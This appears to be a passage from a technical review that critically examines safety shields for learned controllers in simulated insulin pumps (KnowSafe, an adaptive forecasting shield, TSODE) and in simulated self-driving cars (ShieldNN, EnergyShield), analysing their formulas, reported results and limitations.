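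| Quantity | Change per cycle | Change in that rate from one cycle to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −5 to +3 mg/dL | −2.5 to +2.5 mg/dL |
| Insulin on board | −0.1 to +0.1 units | −0.05 to +0.05 units |

These limits make recovery slow. Glucose takes at least ten cycles (50 minutes) to fall from 200 to 150 mg/dL and at least 19 cycles (95 minutes) to rise from 65 to 120. If it is still falling by 5 mg/dL per cycle when it reaches 65, recovery takes at least 110 minutes, because the fastest permitted steps are −2.5, 0 and +2.5, followed by +3 in each later cycle. With only half an hour of warning, a plan can raise glucose by at most 18 mg/dL, so the shield needs the two-hour forecast as well.

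The insulin limits have a similar effect. They rule out any plan in which two units on board wear off in less than 100 minutes. They also rule out a normal meal dose, which would raise insulin on board by several units at once. Excluding meal doses did no harm in these tests because the simulated patients ate nothing.

The planner adapts RRT\*, a robotics algorithm that grows a tree of possible routes from the current state. The planner picks a random combination of glucose and insulin on board, finds the nearest point already in the tree and takes a short step from there toward the random combination. If the step breaks a limit, the planner discards it. Otherwise, it adds the new point and reroutes nearby branches through that point wherever this shortens them. After a fixed number of trials, it selects the shortest path that ends in the target range.

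Without the expert limits, the algorithm found a path in every run, but only 3.4 to 32.0 percent of the paths met the limits, depending on the simulator and the predictor. With the limits, 85.8 to 94.7 percent did. The share should be 100 percent, because the planner discards every step that breaks a limit. Rerouting may explain the shortfall, because it can change how abruptly a path turns at a point, and the published algorithm does not check the limits again afterward.

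The planned paths also averaged 15 cycles in one simulator and 10 in the other, but the stated deadline after an alarm from the 30-minute network is at most six cycles. This deadline is stricter than safety requires. For example, a patient at 100 mg/dL whose glucose is falling by 5 per cycle would drop below 70 in the seventh cycle. A plan within the limits can stop the fall at 97.5 and reach 120 in ten cycles, which is three cycles past the deadline even though the patient never comes near 70. The software that Zhou and colleagues tested probably applied the deadline less strictly than the formula does.

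When only the 30-minute network predicts the hazard, the planner loosens its limits on abrupt changes to find a faster path. Loosening them makes sense for limits that protect the patient's comfort. But some limits describe how slowly the body responds, and a plan that exceeds those may be impossible to follow.

### From the path to the doses

The dosing network receives the planned states and returns one command per cycle. It learned this from recorded runs, in which the program showed it the states that had occurred and trained it to reproduce the commands that had led to them. The training loss again includes expert knowledge:

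$$\text{loss}=\eta\,E(\hat U,U)+(1-\eta)\,k\Big(2\sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{broken rules}}\omega_i\Big)-1\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first term compares the recorded commands $U$ with the network's commands $\hat U$. The second applies the ten corrective rules described earlier, and each broken rule adds its weight $\omega_i$. If every weight is 1, the expression in the large brackets is 0 with no broken rules, 0.46 with one and 0.76 with two, and it never exceeds 1. The factor $k$ scales the penalty to about the size of the first term.

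The rules refer only to categories such as "increase" and "stop", so the program must convert each numerical dose into a category before checking a rule. As written, the penalty then changes only when a dose crosses from one category into another. Neural networks learn from how the loss changes when an output changes slightly, and a constant penalty gives no such signal. A working program therefore needs a smoother conversion.

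Fault injection helps with this training because the simulated faults changed the insulin dose at random times in patients who had not eaten. The data therefore separate the effect of insulin from the effect of food, which one of the networks that Prendin and colleagues trained failed to do.

The dosing network returns doses for any path, including one that no dose can produce. For example, the planned glucose might rise steadily while two units of insulin are still active, but a pump can't remove insulin. *KnowSafe* also doesn't run its planned doses through the predictors before the pump delivers them, so its corrections are checked less than the controller's commands. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem because it searches over commands and forecasts the effects of each.

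As in the hybrid monitors, nothing enforces the rules after training. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that a program could also check the shield's outputs against the rules at run time. This would take little time, since the rules-only version of the shield needed about a tenth of a millisecond per cycle.

### Following and revising the plan

When the shield predicts a hazard, it warns the patient and displays the planned doses. The patient can carry out the plan manually or let the pump do it. In each later cycle, the program compares the measured state with the planned one. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it plans a new path, computes new doses and alerts the patient to the change.

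Recovery mode ends when the patient reaches the target range or the deadline passes. If the deadline passes first, the shield issues another warning and the original controller takes over again. The shield also warns the patient if the planner finds no path.

The predictors do not run while the pump is following a plan, so a small, growing error could stay below the threshold for several cycles without the shield forecasting its effects. A lower threshold would detect such errors sooner but would trigger more replanning. Running the predictors in every cycle would add about 50 milliseconds to each, which is negligible for a pump.

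The published procedure also contains a small error. When the program replans, it resets the count of elapsed cycles to zero before subtracting that count from the deadline, so each new plan gets the full original time. The tested software may do this correctly, but anyone building the shield from the paper would need to swap the two steps.

### Results in hazardous runs

Of the 17,640 runs with injected faults, 6,545 became hazardous without a shield, meaning glucose left the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL at least once. Zhou and colleagues repeated these runs with *KnowSafe* and five alternatives, and counted a run as a success if glucose stayed within that range.

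| Shield | Runs above 180 | Runs below 70 | Of these, below 54 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KnowSafe* | 428 | 44 | 0 | 92.8% |
| *KnowSafe* without the planner | 467 | 285 | 0 | 88.5% |
| Direct neural controller | 499 | 459 | 39 | 85.4% |
| Same pipeline without expert knowledge | 2,492 | 603 | 66 | 52.7% |
| Rules alone | 1,421 | 1,792 | 370 | 50.9% |
| One-step model | 1,481 | 3,685 | 716 | 21.1% |

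The direct neural controller computes its own dose from the sensor readings and takes over when the accumulated difference between its doses and the original controller's becomes too large. The one-step model uses equations for the patient's physiology to predict glucose one cycle ahead.

Adding the planner reduced failed runs from 752 to 472, and 241 of the 280 prevented failures were cases of low glucose. Without the planner, the network chooses one dose at a time, although each dose keeps acting for hours. The planner can account for these later effects because it plans a sequence of doses.

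Expert knowledge made a much larger difference, but the experiment can't show which part of it mattered most, because the version without it lacked the penalty in the forecasts, the limits in the planner and the rules in the dosing network. The unrestricted planner is a more likely cause of that version's poor result than reliance on data alone, since it gave the dosing network paths that a patient's body could not follow. The direct neural controller also used no expert knowledge, yet it succeeded in 85.4 percent of runs. Removing one kind of expert knowledge at a time would test whether the planner was the cause.

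The rules alone prevented about half the hazards, as the fixed corrections did in 2021. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the rules not specifying amounts. Rules can specify amounts, however. Kwon and colleagues later built a rule-based shield, modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps, that blocks insulin and recommends, for example, 15 grams of carbohydrate when glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. But this rule acts only after glucose is low, so it would not count as a success in the table.

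The one-step model's warnings again came too late, and glucose fell below 70 in more than half of its runs. A fairer comparison would have used the same physiological equations to forecast two hours ahead, so this result does not show that they are a poor basis for a shield.

Zhou and colleagues also built the competing shields themselves. The one-step model and the direct neural controller are based on methods that other groups designed for vehicles, and adapting them to insulin required new models and settings. Those groups might have achieved better results.

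### How large the improvement is

The abstract gives *KnowSafe*'s success rate as "at least 76% higher" than those of the rules alone and the data-driven method. This is the relative difference between 92.8 and 52.7 percent, which are 40.1 percentage points apart. The comparison leaves out the two strongest alternatives. In relative terms, *KnowSafe*'s success rate is 8.7 percent higher than the direct neural controller's and 4.9 percent higher than that of the version without the planner.

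Counting failures is more favourable to *KnowSafe* but still fair. It had about half as many failed runs as the direct neural controller and less than a tenth as many cases of low glucose. In its runs, glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL, the level at which low glucose becomes more serious.

The remaining failures were also mild. Glucose stayed between 65.7 and 201.6 mg/dL across all runs with *KnowSafe*, compared with 20.4 to 355.3 mg/dL without a shield. About 91 percent of the failed runs involved high glucose, which is less urgent than low glucose when it is this slight and brief. Still, 472 runs, or about one in 14, were hazardous by Zhou and colleagues' own definition, although they described the result as preventing all high and low glucose hazards.

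### False alarms and the harm they cause

To check whether the shields harmed patients who needed no correction, Zhou and colleagues tested them on the other 11,095 runs, in which glucose had stayed in range without help. *KnowSafe* intervened needlessly in 5.4 percent of these runs and caused no new hazards. The direct neural controller intervened in 96.9 percent and caused a hazard in 21.3 percent.

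The direct neural controller failed in 958 of the hazardous runs and created about 2,360 new hazards. In total, about 19 percent of all its runs ended in a failure or a new hazard, compared with 2.7 percent for *KnowSafe*.

The gap would be even wider in real use because dangerous faults are rare. Suppose that one night in 100 would be hazardous without a shield and that the rates from the simulations apply. The direct neural controller would then cause about 21 hazardous nights per 100, while *KnowSafe* would reduce the average from one to 0.07. *KnowSafe* would also raise about five false alarms for every real one.

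The false-alarm rate could be different on ordinary nights. All 11,095 harmless runs contained an injected fault that did not cause a hazard. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been reasonable reactions to a real error in the controller, so a night without faults might produce fewer. Meals and exercise could produce more, because both change glucose in ways that were absent from the networks' training data.

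The experiments also don't rule out new hazards from needless interventions. None appeared in about 600 such interventions (the 5.4 percent), but even if these were independent, the true rate of harm could still be about one in 200. Many of the runs were nearly identical, so the rate could be somewhat higher.

The rules alone raised twice as many false alarms as the pipeline without expert knowledge but caused far fewer new hazards. This is a good reason to use expert rules to choose the correction as well as to raise the alarm, because the rules keep an unnecessary dose change in a plausible direction.

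### Deliberate interference

Zhou and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew how the shield worked and stopped interfering whenever continuing would have triggered an alarm. No runs with *KnowSafe* left the safe range, compared with 2,958 for the pipeline without expert knowledge and 5,026 for the one-step model.

The 100 percent success rate is higher than the 92.8 percent for ordinary faults because the attacker gave up whenever the shield would have responded. The test therefore measures how much harm is possible without an alarm, and is only weak evidence of how well the shield corrects a dangerous command. It suggests that, with the two-hour forecast, the kinds of interference in the fault list could not cause harm without triggering an alarm. A test in which the attacker continued after an alarm would be closer to the runs with persistent faults.

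The experiment also assumed that nobody could alter the shield. In practice, this requires protected hardware or memory. If the shield ran as an app on the same phone as the controller, one security flaw could affect both.

### False sensor readings

*KnowSafe*'s forecasts and corrections depend on the glucose sensor, but Zhou and colleagues did not test *KnowSafe* with false readings in the first version of their paper (2023). *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, points to the same weakness in Simplex, since a verified backup controller does not protect against falsified sensor data.

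For the journal version, Zhou and colleagues added a program that compares each reading $x_t$ with a forecast $\hat x_t$ from earlier data and keeps a running total of the differences:

$$S(t)=\max\big(0,\;S(t-1)+\lvert x_t-\hat x_t\rvert-b\big).$$

The allowance $b$ prevents small everyday errors from accumulating. If $b$ is 2 mg/dL and the sensor reads 5 mg/dL too high in every cycle, the total rises by 3 mg/dL each time. It would pass an alarm threshold of 10 mg/dL after four cycles, or 20 minutes. A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but makes false alarms more likely.

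With a low enough threshold, the program detected every simulated case of false data. The researchers then assumed that the patient ignored the alert. The shield discarded the suspicious readings, reconstructed the current state from the last trustworthy ones and planned its corrections from there. The success rate fell from 92.8 to 88.7 percent. The share of runs with high glucose rose from 6.5 to 7.8 percent, and the share with low glucose rose from 0.7 to 3.5 percent.

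The overall decline was modest, but cases of low glucose became five times as common. Detecting the false readings left less time for correction, and errors in the reconstruction made the doses less accurate. Reconstruction also works only for a limited time, because the model's errors can't be corrected without new measurements.

The simulation left out a further problem that would arise with a real patient. If glucose drops faster than expected after exercise, the readings will differ from the forecast even though the sensor is working. The program can't determine from this difference whether the sensor or the body has changed. If it treats the sensor as faulty, the shield will discard correct readings just when the patient needs a warning. A finger-prick blood test could show whether the sensor is right, but only if the patient is awake to do it.

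### Computing time

On a desktop computer, the predictors took 46.5 milliseconds per cycle. When the shield entered recovery mode, the planner took another 25.3 milliseconds and the dosing network 28.7. The total of about 100 milliseconds is negligible in a five-minute control cycle, and the shield does no heavy computation while the pump is following a plan.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an optimised version on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that some people use in home-built insulin systems. It used 38 megabytes of extra memory and took 25.3 milliseconds to enter recovery mode. The reported time for normal operation, 18 microseconds, is probably a mistake, because it would make the Pi about 2,600 times faster than the desktop. Even 18 milliseconds would be easily fast enough. Memory is a greater obstacle for a pump's own microcontroller, and Zhou and colleagues suggested running the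 shield on a smartphone instead.

For a car, 100 milliseconds could take up an entire control cycle. Zhou and colleagues limited the method to machines whose control cycle is longer than the time the method takes to compute, and whose safe states experts can define with a few measured quantities. Glucose control meets both conditions, but driving on a busy street involves many more quantities, such as the positions and speeds of every nearby car and pedestrian.

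### New patients and new controllers

*KnowSafe* needs separate training for each patient and controller. Its predictors receive commands only up to the present, so any two-hour forecast depends on an implicit assumption about what the controller will do next. The networks learn this assumption from runs with a particular controller. If someone replaces OpenAPS with a neural-network controller, the same glucose readings may lead to different doses, and the old forecasts may be wrong even for the same patient.

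Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that changes in the system's configuration, the patient's physiology or the surroundings require recalibration or retraining. A neural-network controller that keeps learning from its patient would change the configuration repeatedly. After each update, the shield would need new training data, including simulated faults. Until it was retrained, its forecasts would be based on the previous version of the controller. A predictor that takes the planned future commands as an input would depend less on the controller, but it would still have to learn how each new patient responds to insulin.

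## Simulated tests of learned insulin controllers on new patients

*KnowSafe* protects conventional controllers and needs training data from each patient. Kwon and colleagues tested a harder setting, in which a neural network learns to dose one simulated patient and then treats others. The shield has to forecast glucose for those new patients from a short history.

### How training enforces a limit

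A common way to keep a controller's expected cost under its limit is to put a price $\lambda$ on the cost. The training program maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and after each round of simulated treatment it updates the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\big).$$

Here $\hat C$ is the cost measured in that round, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. If the patient spent 8 percent of the time at low glucose and the limit is 5 percent, the penalty weight rises by $0.03\eta$, so the next round discourages low glucose more strongly. Once the measured cost is below the limit, the penalty weight falls, and the controller gains little in training from reducing the cost further.

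This procedure depends on how the training patient responds to insulin. Suppose each unit lowers that patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the controller learns to give two units at 200 mg/dL to bring it down to 120. If another patient's glucose falls by 70 mg/dL per unit, the same dose brings it down to 60. The controller still satisfies the limit for the training patient, on whom the program checked it.

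A trained controller can also exceed the limits set during training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, 2026) used this method and allowed glucose to be below 90 mg/dL up to 5 percent of the time and above 140 up to 20 percent. Over three days with one simulated adult, glucose was below 90 for 4.3 percent of the time but above 140 for 45 percent. Across ten simulated adults, the average time below 90 was 7.5 percent, which also exceeded the limit.

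### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

Kwon and colleagues built a simulator in which the controller can recommend a bolus and an amount of carbohydrate every five minutes. A bolus is a single dose of insulin on top of any background supply, which runs at a fixed rate. The team compared eight algorithms on simulated children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. People with type 2 diabetes still produce some insulin but respond weakly to it.

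Each controller trained on a single patient for five million steps, or about 48 years of simulated treatment. It then treated nine other patients of the same age group and diabetes type for seven days, without further training.

With the algorithm Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), time in range fell from 87.3 percent on the training patients to 76.7 percent on the new ones, a loss of about two and a half hours a day. With six of the other algorithms, it fell by between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points. The goals were more than 80 percent of time in range and an average below 5 on the glucose risk score used in the fault-injection experiments. On average, these seven algorithms met both goals on their training patients and neither on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, kept even its training patients in range only 37 percent of the time.

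The controllers received 14 inputs, including glucose, active insulin and the time until the next scheduled meal, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin. The simulator scaled their doses to a maximum set for each patient, which can partly correct for differences between patients.

The length of the test does not explain the drop, because Kwon and colleagues also ran the training patients for seven days. But the patients chosen for training may have been easier to treat. Training a separate controller on each of the nine other patients would show how much of the drop comes from the change of patient.

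Even for the unshielded controllers, the simulator rejected any bolus while the sensor read below 70 mg/dL, enforced a gap between boluses and allowed at most eight a day. A controller connected directly to a pump without these limits could do worse.

### A forecast fitted to each patient

The shield's predictor uses neural ordinary differential equations, networks that compute how fast a hidden state is changing. A program adds up these changes to get a forecast. The predictor contains several such networks, and each has learned a different pattern of glucose changes.

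For a new patient, the program compares the patterns with the patient's recent history and mixes them using the weights

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\lVert Gw-y\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The columns of $G$ contain each pattern's predictions for recent periods, and $y$ contains the glucose changes that the sensor recorded. The second term keeps the weights small so that noise doesn't produce an extreme mixture. If one pattern predicts a fall of 10 mg/dL after a dose and another predicts 30, a patient whose glucose fell by 25 gets a mixture closer to the second. Calculating the weights requires no retraining.

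This fitting reduced the average error on unseen test data by only 1 to 10 percent compared with using one fixed mixture for each diabetes type. The remaining error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes who used a pump to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1.

The average error exceeded the shield's 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups, including all three with type 1 diabetes. Kwon and colleagues set this margin at about twice the typical error in their main accuracy test, so it is probably too small for many of the patients the shield is supposed to protect. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) combines a similar mixture of learned patterns with adaptive conformal prediction.

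### One decision with three doses

The shield pairs each of the boluses the controller is most likely to choose with every available amount of carbohydrate, then forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each combination. It penalises a combination if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold set somewhat below 180 mg/dL.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate one decision. A patient's glucose is 150 mg/dL, half a unit of insulin is still active, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The patient is eating no carbohydrate, and the controller is choosing between three boluses.

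| Bolus | Controller's probability | Lowest forecast | Penalised? | Probability after a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 70% | 50 mg/dL | Yes | 1.5% |
| 1 unit | 25% | 90 mg/dL | No | 82.0% |
| None | 5% | 130 mg/dL | No | 16.4% |

The penalty divides the probability of the two-unit bolus by 148, and the program then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 100 percent. If the controller draws its dose at random from these probabilities, it will still give the dangerous dose about once in 65 such decisions. A penalty of 10 would reduce that to about once in 9,400. Kwon and colleagues tried penalties of 5, 10 and 15 and kept the best for each algorithm.

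Lops, Manfredi and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Technique for Automated Insulin Delivery*, used invalid action masking, which removes forbidden doses from the controller's options. This works as long as at least one acceptable dose always remains.

The forecast check is off when glucose is below 80 mg/dL, and the emergency carbohydrate rule takes over below 60, so the theorem about permitted doses doesn't cover every dose the patient receives.

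When glucose is already high, the published rule also penalises every dose the shield checks by the same amount. At 200 mg/dL, for example, the forecast for every dose starts above the upper threshold. The penalty therefore doesn't make a dose that would cause severe hypoglycaemia any less likely relative to a sensible correction, and it makes unchecked doses more likely. This matters because controllers tend to give large doses when glucose is high, though the software may handle this case differently.

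Another rule, listed in the paper's appendix, penalises all but the two smallest bolus settings while glucose is between 70 and 180. Kwon and colleagues did not test this cap separately from the forecasts, so some of the benefit may come from discouraging large doses. The shield also acted often, in 17 to 34 percent of decisions depending on the algorithm.

### Gains by type of diabetes

The table gives the change in results on new patients when the shield was added, averaged over all eight algorithms.

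| Diabetes type | Average gain in time in range | Range across algorithms | Average change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 points | −0.2 to 8.1 | −1.2 |
| Type 2 with a pump | 7.8 points | 2.0 to 14.2 | −1.6 |
| Type 2 without a pump | 4.4 points | 0.7 to 11.8 | −1.1 |

The gains of 13 to 14 points in the abstract are for two strong algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, in type 2 patients with a pump. In type 1 patients, the same algorithms gained 4.7 and 8.1 points. The paper also gives an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, close to the average without the two weakest algorithms.

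Kwon and colleagues suggest that shielding helps more in type 2 diabetes because those patients differ more from the training patient. Forecast errors were also smaller in type 2 than in type 1, which could be another reason. Neither explanation accounts for the modest gains in type 2 patients without a pump, for whom forecasts were about as accurate as for type 2 patients with one. In the group without a pump, the shield also made glucose more variable for three of the eight algorithms, probably because the emergency carbohydrate caused sudden rises.

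In a second experiment, the shield still helped when patients ignored some recommendations, though less. The average gain across all algorithms and diabetes types was 4.9 points when patients followed every recommendation and 3.2 points when they followed three quarters or half of them.

But CPO's average gain with full compliance was 3.5 points in this experiment, compared with 7.8 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With only three training runs per controller, the exact gains for individual algorithms are uncertain.

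### Fixed rules that made control worse

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues ran the same tests with their rule-based shield, which has three rules:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it forces the patient to eat, for example, 15 grams of carbohydrate and blocks all boluses.
- Above 250 mg/dL, it forces a correction bolus if less than two units are active.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks all boluses.

The next table gives averages over the eight algorithms for new patients with type 1 diabetes.

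| Shield | Time in range | Risk score | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 7.6 | 11.4% | 6.8% |
| Fixed rules | 70.5% | 10.0 | 2.9% | 15.4% |
| Predictive | 77.9% | 6.3 | 7.1% | 6.2% |

Across all three diabetes types, the fixed rules reduced time in range in 18 of the 24 pairings of algorithm and type and raised the risk score in 23.

Kwon and colleagues attribute this to a cycle of overcorrection. When glucose passes 250, the rule forces a bolus. Glucose may then fall too far, and blocking further boluses below 100 comes too late to stop it. Below 70, the patient has to eat, and the carbohydrate raises glucose again.

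The timing of the emergency carbohydrate could make these swings larger. Carbohydrate takes time to raise glucose, but the rule is checked every five minutes, and the simulator waives its usual gap between meals while glucose is below 70. As described, the rule could force 15 grams in each of three consecutive cycles, a total of 45 grams, or about a small meal. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) avoided this in its simulations by waiting 15 minutes between treatments.

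These results don't show that fixed rules are generally harmful. Commercial pumps that suspend insulin at low glucose stop the background supply, but this shield could only block boluses. The rules also prevented low glucose, the more urgent danger, much better than the predictive shield did. For CPO in type 1, they reduced low-glucose events from 12.4 to 1.8 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the predictive shield. A better design might keep the strict rules for low glucose, space out the carbohydrate and drop the forced correction bolus.

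Fixed rules can also do better when the controller is poor, because a rule that forbids a dose outright works regardless of the probability the controller gives that dose. The predictive shield only adjusts the controller's probabilities, so it has little effect when the controller gives a bad dose a very high probability. A penalty of 5, for example, lowers the probability of a dangerous dose only from 99.99 percent to 98.5 percent.

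The fixed rules gave a higher time in range than the predictive shield in only one of the 24 pairings. With PCPO in type 2 patients without a pump, time in range was 47.3 percent with the rules and 45.4 percent with the shield. Both results are so poor that replacing the controller would be the sensible response.

### TSODE: a calibrated forecast over half an hour

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) presents TSODE, a system that combines a simpler learned controller with a forecasting shield. TSODE sorts each situation into one of 91 categories by glucose level and trend. For each category, it records how well each of 16 doses, from 0 to 3 units, has worked.

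During training, the controller chooses doses by Thompson sampling. For each dose $a$, it draws a random score from a normal distribution,

$$\tilde r_a\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu_a,\;\sigma_a^2/n_a\right),$$

and gives the dose with the highest score. Here $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the mean and variance of past rewards, and $n_a$ is the number of times the controller has tried the dose. Rarely tried doses have widely spread scores, so they sometimes win and the controller learns more about them. In the final test, the controller simply picks the dose with the highest average reward. It also adds insulin for scheduled or predicted meals.

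A neural forecaster then predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes. The shield checks both the forecast's weighted average and its overall slope, with an error margin estimated by conformal prediction. If the dose fails either check, the program searches for the largest lower dose that passes both, and gives no insulin if it finds none. Other fixed rules limit active insulin and late-night doses.

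This check can miss delayed hypoglycaemia because most of a dose's effect comes after the forecast ends. It can also miss a low value at the end of the forecast because it uses an average. If glucose falls steadily from 100 to 70 over the half hour, the plain average is about 84, and TSODE's average is higher because it gives earlier values more weight. The slope check may detect such a fall, but the shield skips both forecast checks when glucose is high and rising. That often happens after meals, when several doses can build up.

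Liu and colleagues trained the controller for 30 simulated days on each patient and tested it for the next 14, with the same four meals every day. Across six adults, time in range averaged 83.8 percent and time below 70 mg/dL averaged 8.8 percent. The abstract gives time in range as 87.9 percent, which matches the average for the three adults whose individual results the paper lists.

### Low glucose against the clinical target

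The usual clinical target for adults is to spend less than 4 percent of the time, or just under an hour a day, below 70 mg/dL. With TSODE, simulated patients averaged 8.8 percent, which is more than twice the target and over two hours a day. Liu and colleagues emphasise that TSODE reduced time below 70 by about 60 percent compared with the other automatic controllers, but patients on those controllers spent more than a fifth of the time below 70.

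| Controller | Simulated patients | Time in range | Time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSODE | Six adults | 83.8% | 8.8% |
| Proportional-integral-derivative, same test | Six adults | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| TSODE, trained on two other adults | Adult 5 | 88.9% | 3.8% |
| Baldisseri and colleagues, no safety constraint | Adult 1 | 88.9% | 6.4% |
| Baldisseri and colleagues, price on unsafe states | Adult 1 | 89.2% | 0% |
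| Baldisseri and colleagues, barrier conditions | Adult 1 | 89.8% | 0% |

TSODE met the target in its one test on a new patient, adult 5, but this patient was relatively easy to treat. The proportional-integral-derivative controller kept the same adult in range 89.3 percent of the time, with 10.0 percent below 70, so TSODE's only advantage on this patient was in avoiding low glucose. The paper makes that advantage look larger by comparing TSODE's result for adult 5 with the other controllers' results for adult 1. The change of patient also more than doubled TSODE's time below 70, which was 1.7 percent when it had trained on adult 5 directly.

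The two constrained controllers from Baldisseri and colleagues eliminated time below 70 mg/dL for adult 1, but the test lasted only three days. Across ten adults, the unconstrained network kept glucose between 90 and 140 mg/dL for slightly more of the time than either constrained controller, while the controller with a penalty on unsafe states cut time below 90 from 15.6 to 7.5 percent. The constraint clearly reduced low glucose, but time below 90 isn't enough to tell whether all ten patients met the target for time below 70.

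The low-glucose percentages that Kwon and colleagues report can't be compared with the target either. The researchers describe them as frequencies of events, and the percentages for low, high and in-range glucose don't add up to 100.

A shield's threshold affects how much low glucose it allows. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a learned forecaster to reject doses predicted to bring glucose below 54 mg/dL, and a separate safety controller for cases where every dose fails this check. Time in range reached 72.5 percent, a little higher than with their baseline, without an increase in severe low or high glucose. But a dose predicted to bring the patient to 60 mg/dL passes the check, so a patient can spend more than 4 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL even when the shield works as designed.

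## Simulated tests of shields for driving

*KnowSafe* takes 100 milliseconds to make a correction, which is negligible for an insulin pump, but a car at 20 m/s travels two metres in that time. The delay also adds to the response time in the safe-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In the earlier example with both cars at 20 m/s, increasing the response time from 1.0 to 1.1 seconds raises the minimum gap from 56.5 to 59.8 metres. The gap grows by 3.3 metres, rather than two, because the follower may accelerate during the extra 0.1 seconds and then has to brake from a higher speed.

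Other road users also react to what a car seems about to do. Another driver may slow down, speed up or wait, whereas a patient's body doesn't adjust in anticipation of what the pump will do. Software also has to infer the traffic situation from camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, because no sensor measures it directly. The software can miss another car.

### Steering around a pedestrian

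Early tests left out most of these difficulties. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, built a shield that corrects only the steering and considers one stationary obstacle at a time. It needs the distance $r$ to the obstacle's centre and the angle $\xi$ of the car's heading, which is 180 degrees when the car points straight at the obstacle, 90 when it passes side-on and 0 when it drives away. The barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set, is

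$$h=\frac{\sigma\cos(\xi/2)+1-\sigma}{\bar r}-\frac1r.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the closest permitted distance and $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much more room the car needs when it faces the obstacle. With the experimental values of $\bar r=4$ metres and $\sigma=0.48$, the edge of the safe set is 4 metres from the obstacle for a car driving directly away from it, 4.7 metres for one passing side-on and 7.7 metres for one heading straight at it.

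A program verifies that, for every heading on this edge, at least one steering angle keeps the car in the set. It then builds a small neural network that gives the range of safe angles for each heading, and the shield clips the controller's steering to that range. The program assembles this network from straight line segments instead of training it on data, so it is a neural network only in form. All the knowledge in the shield comes from experts, who supply the car's dimensions, its steering limit, the safety radius and the barrier formula.

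Ferlez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three controllers in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The task was to follow a curved road with pedestrians standing on it. They trained one controller on an empty road, one with pedestrians, and one with pedestrians and the shield. They then ran each controller for 200 episodes with the shield on and 200 with it off.

| Controller's training | Hit a pedestrian, shield off | Hit a pedestrian, shield on | Track completed, shield off | Track completed, shield on |
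|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 99.5% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 98.8% |
| Pedestrians, no shield | 8.5% | 0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Pedestrians and shield | 44% | 0% | 62.4% | 100% |

When the researchers shifted the pedestrians' positions at random, the collision rate without the shield rose to 34 percent for the second controller and 60 percent for the third. Both rates stayed at zero with the shield, but 200 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 percent.

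The third controller, which was trained with a shield, hit pedestrians about five times as often as the second once the shield was off, presumably because the shield had prevented the collisions the controller would have learned from. Training a controller this way makes it more dangerous if its shield fails.

The shield's main drawback was worse lane-keeping. By the end of training, the controller trained with the shield hit the kerb in 30 percent of episodes, compared with 8 percent for the one trained without it. Ferlez and colleagues explained that the shield steers the car away from the pedestrian and toward the roadside, which they had not defined as unsafe. The shielded car must have kept to the road better in the test runs, because it completed the whole track and hitting the kerb would have ended the episode. The main paper doesn't include a count of how often the shield changed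 the steering.

The way the shield is built may have contributed to these kerb hits. Any steering angle that is safe at the edge of the set is provably safe further out, so the shield applies the edge's steering limits at every distance. This keeps the network simple, but it can turn the car away from a pedestrian who is still far ahead.

The guarantee also does not account for tyre grip. At full lock, the model car turns in a circle with a radius of about 4.5 metres. Driving that circle at 45 km/h, the top speed in the experiment, would require a sideways acceleration of 35 m/s², over three times what ordinary tyres can provide. CARLA's vehicle physics are more detailed than the model's, and Ferlez and colleagues attributed the few remaining collisions to this difference. Steering away early may have kept the number of collisions low.

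### How long a command stays safe

*ShieldNN* assumes the shield has the car's current state and acts at once. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) extends it to delayed commands. To save energy, the car sends sensor data to a roadside computer, which runs the large driving network and returns a command. The car keeps following its last command while it waits, so the shield must determine how long that command stays safe.

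The shield computes this time, $\nu$, by solving

$$\sqrt2\,L_h\,\lVert f(x,u)\rVert\,\nu\,e^{L_f\nu}=h(x).$$

The right side is the current safety margin, and the left side is an upper bound on how much that margin can shrink in time $\nu$. This bound depends on how fast the state is changing, $\lVert f(x,u)\rVert$, how strongly the margin responds to the state, $L_h$, and how much the motion can change, $L_f$. The shield converts $\nu$ to whole control cycles, rounding down, and subtracts one cycle for perception time.

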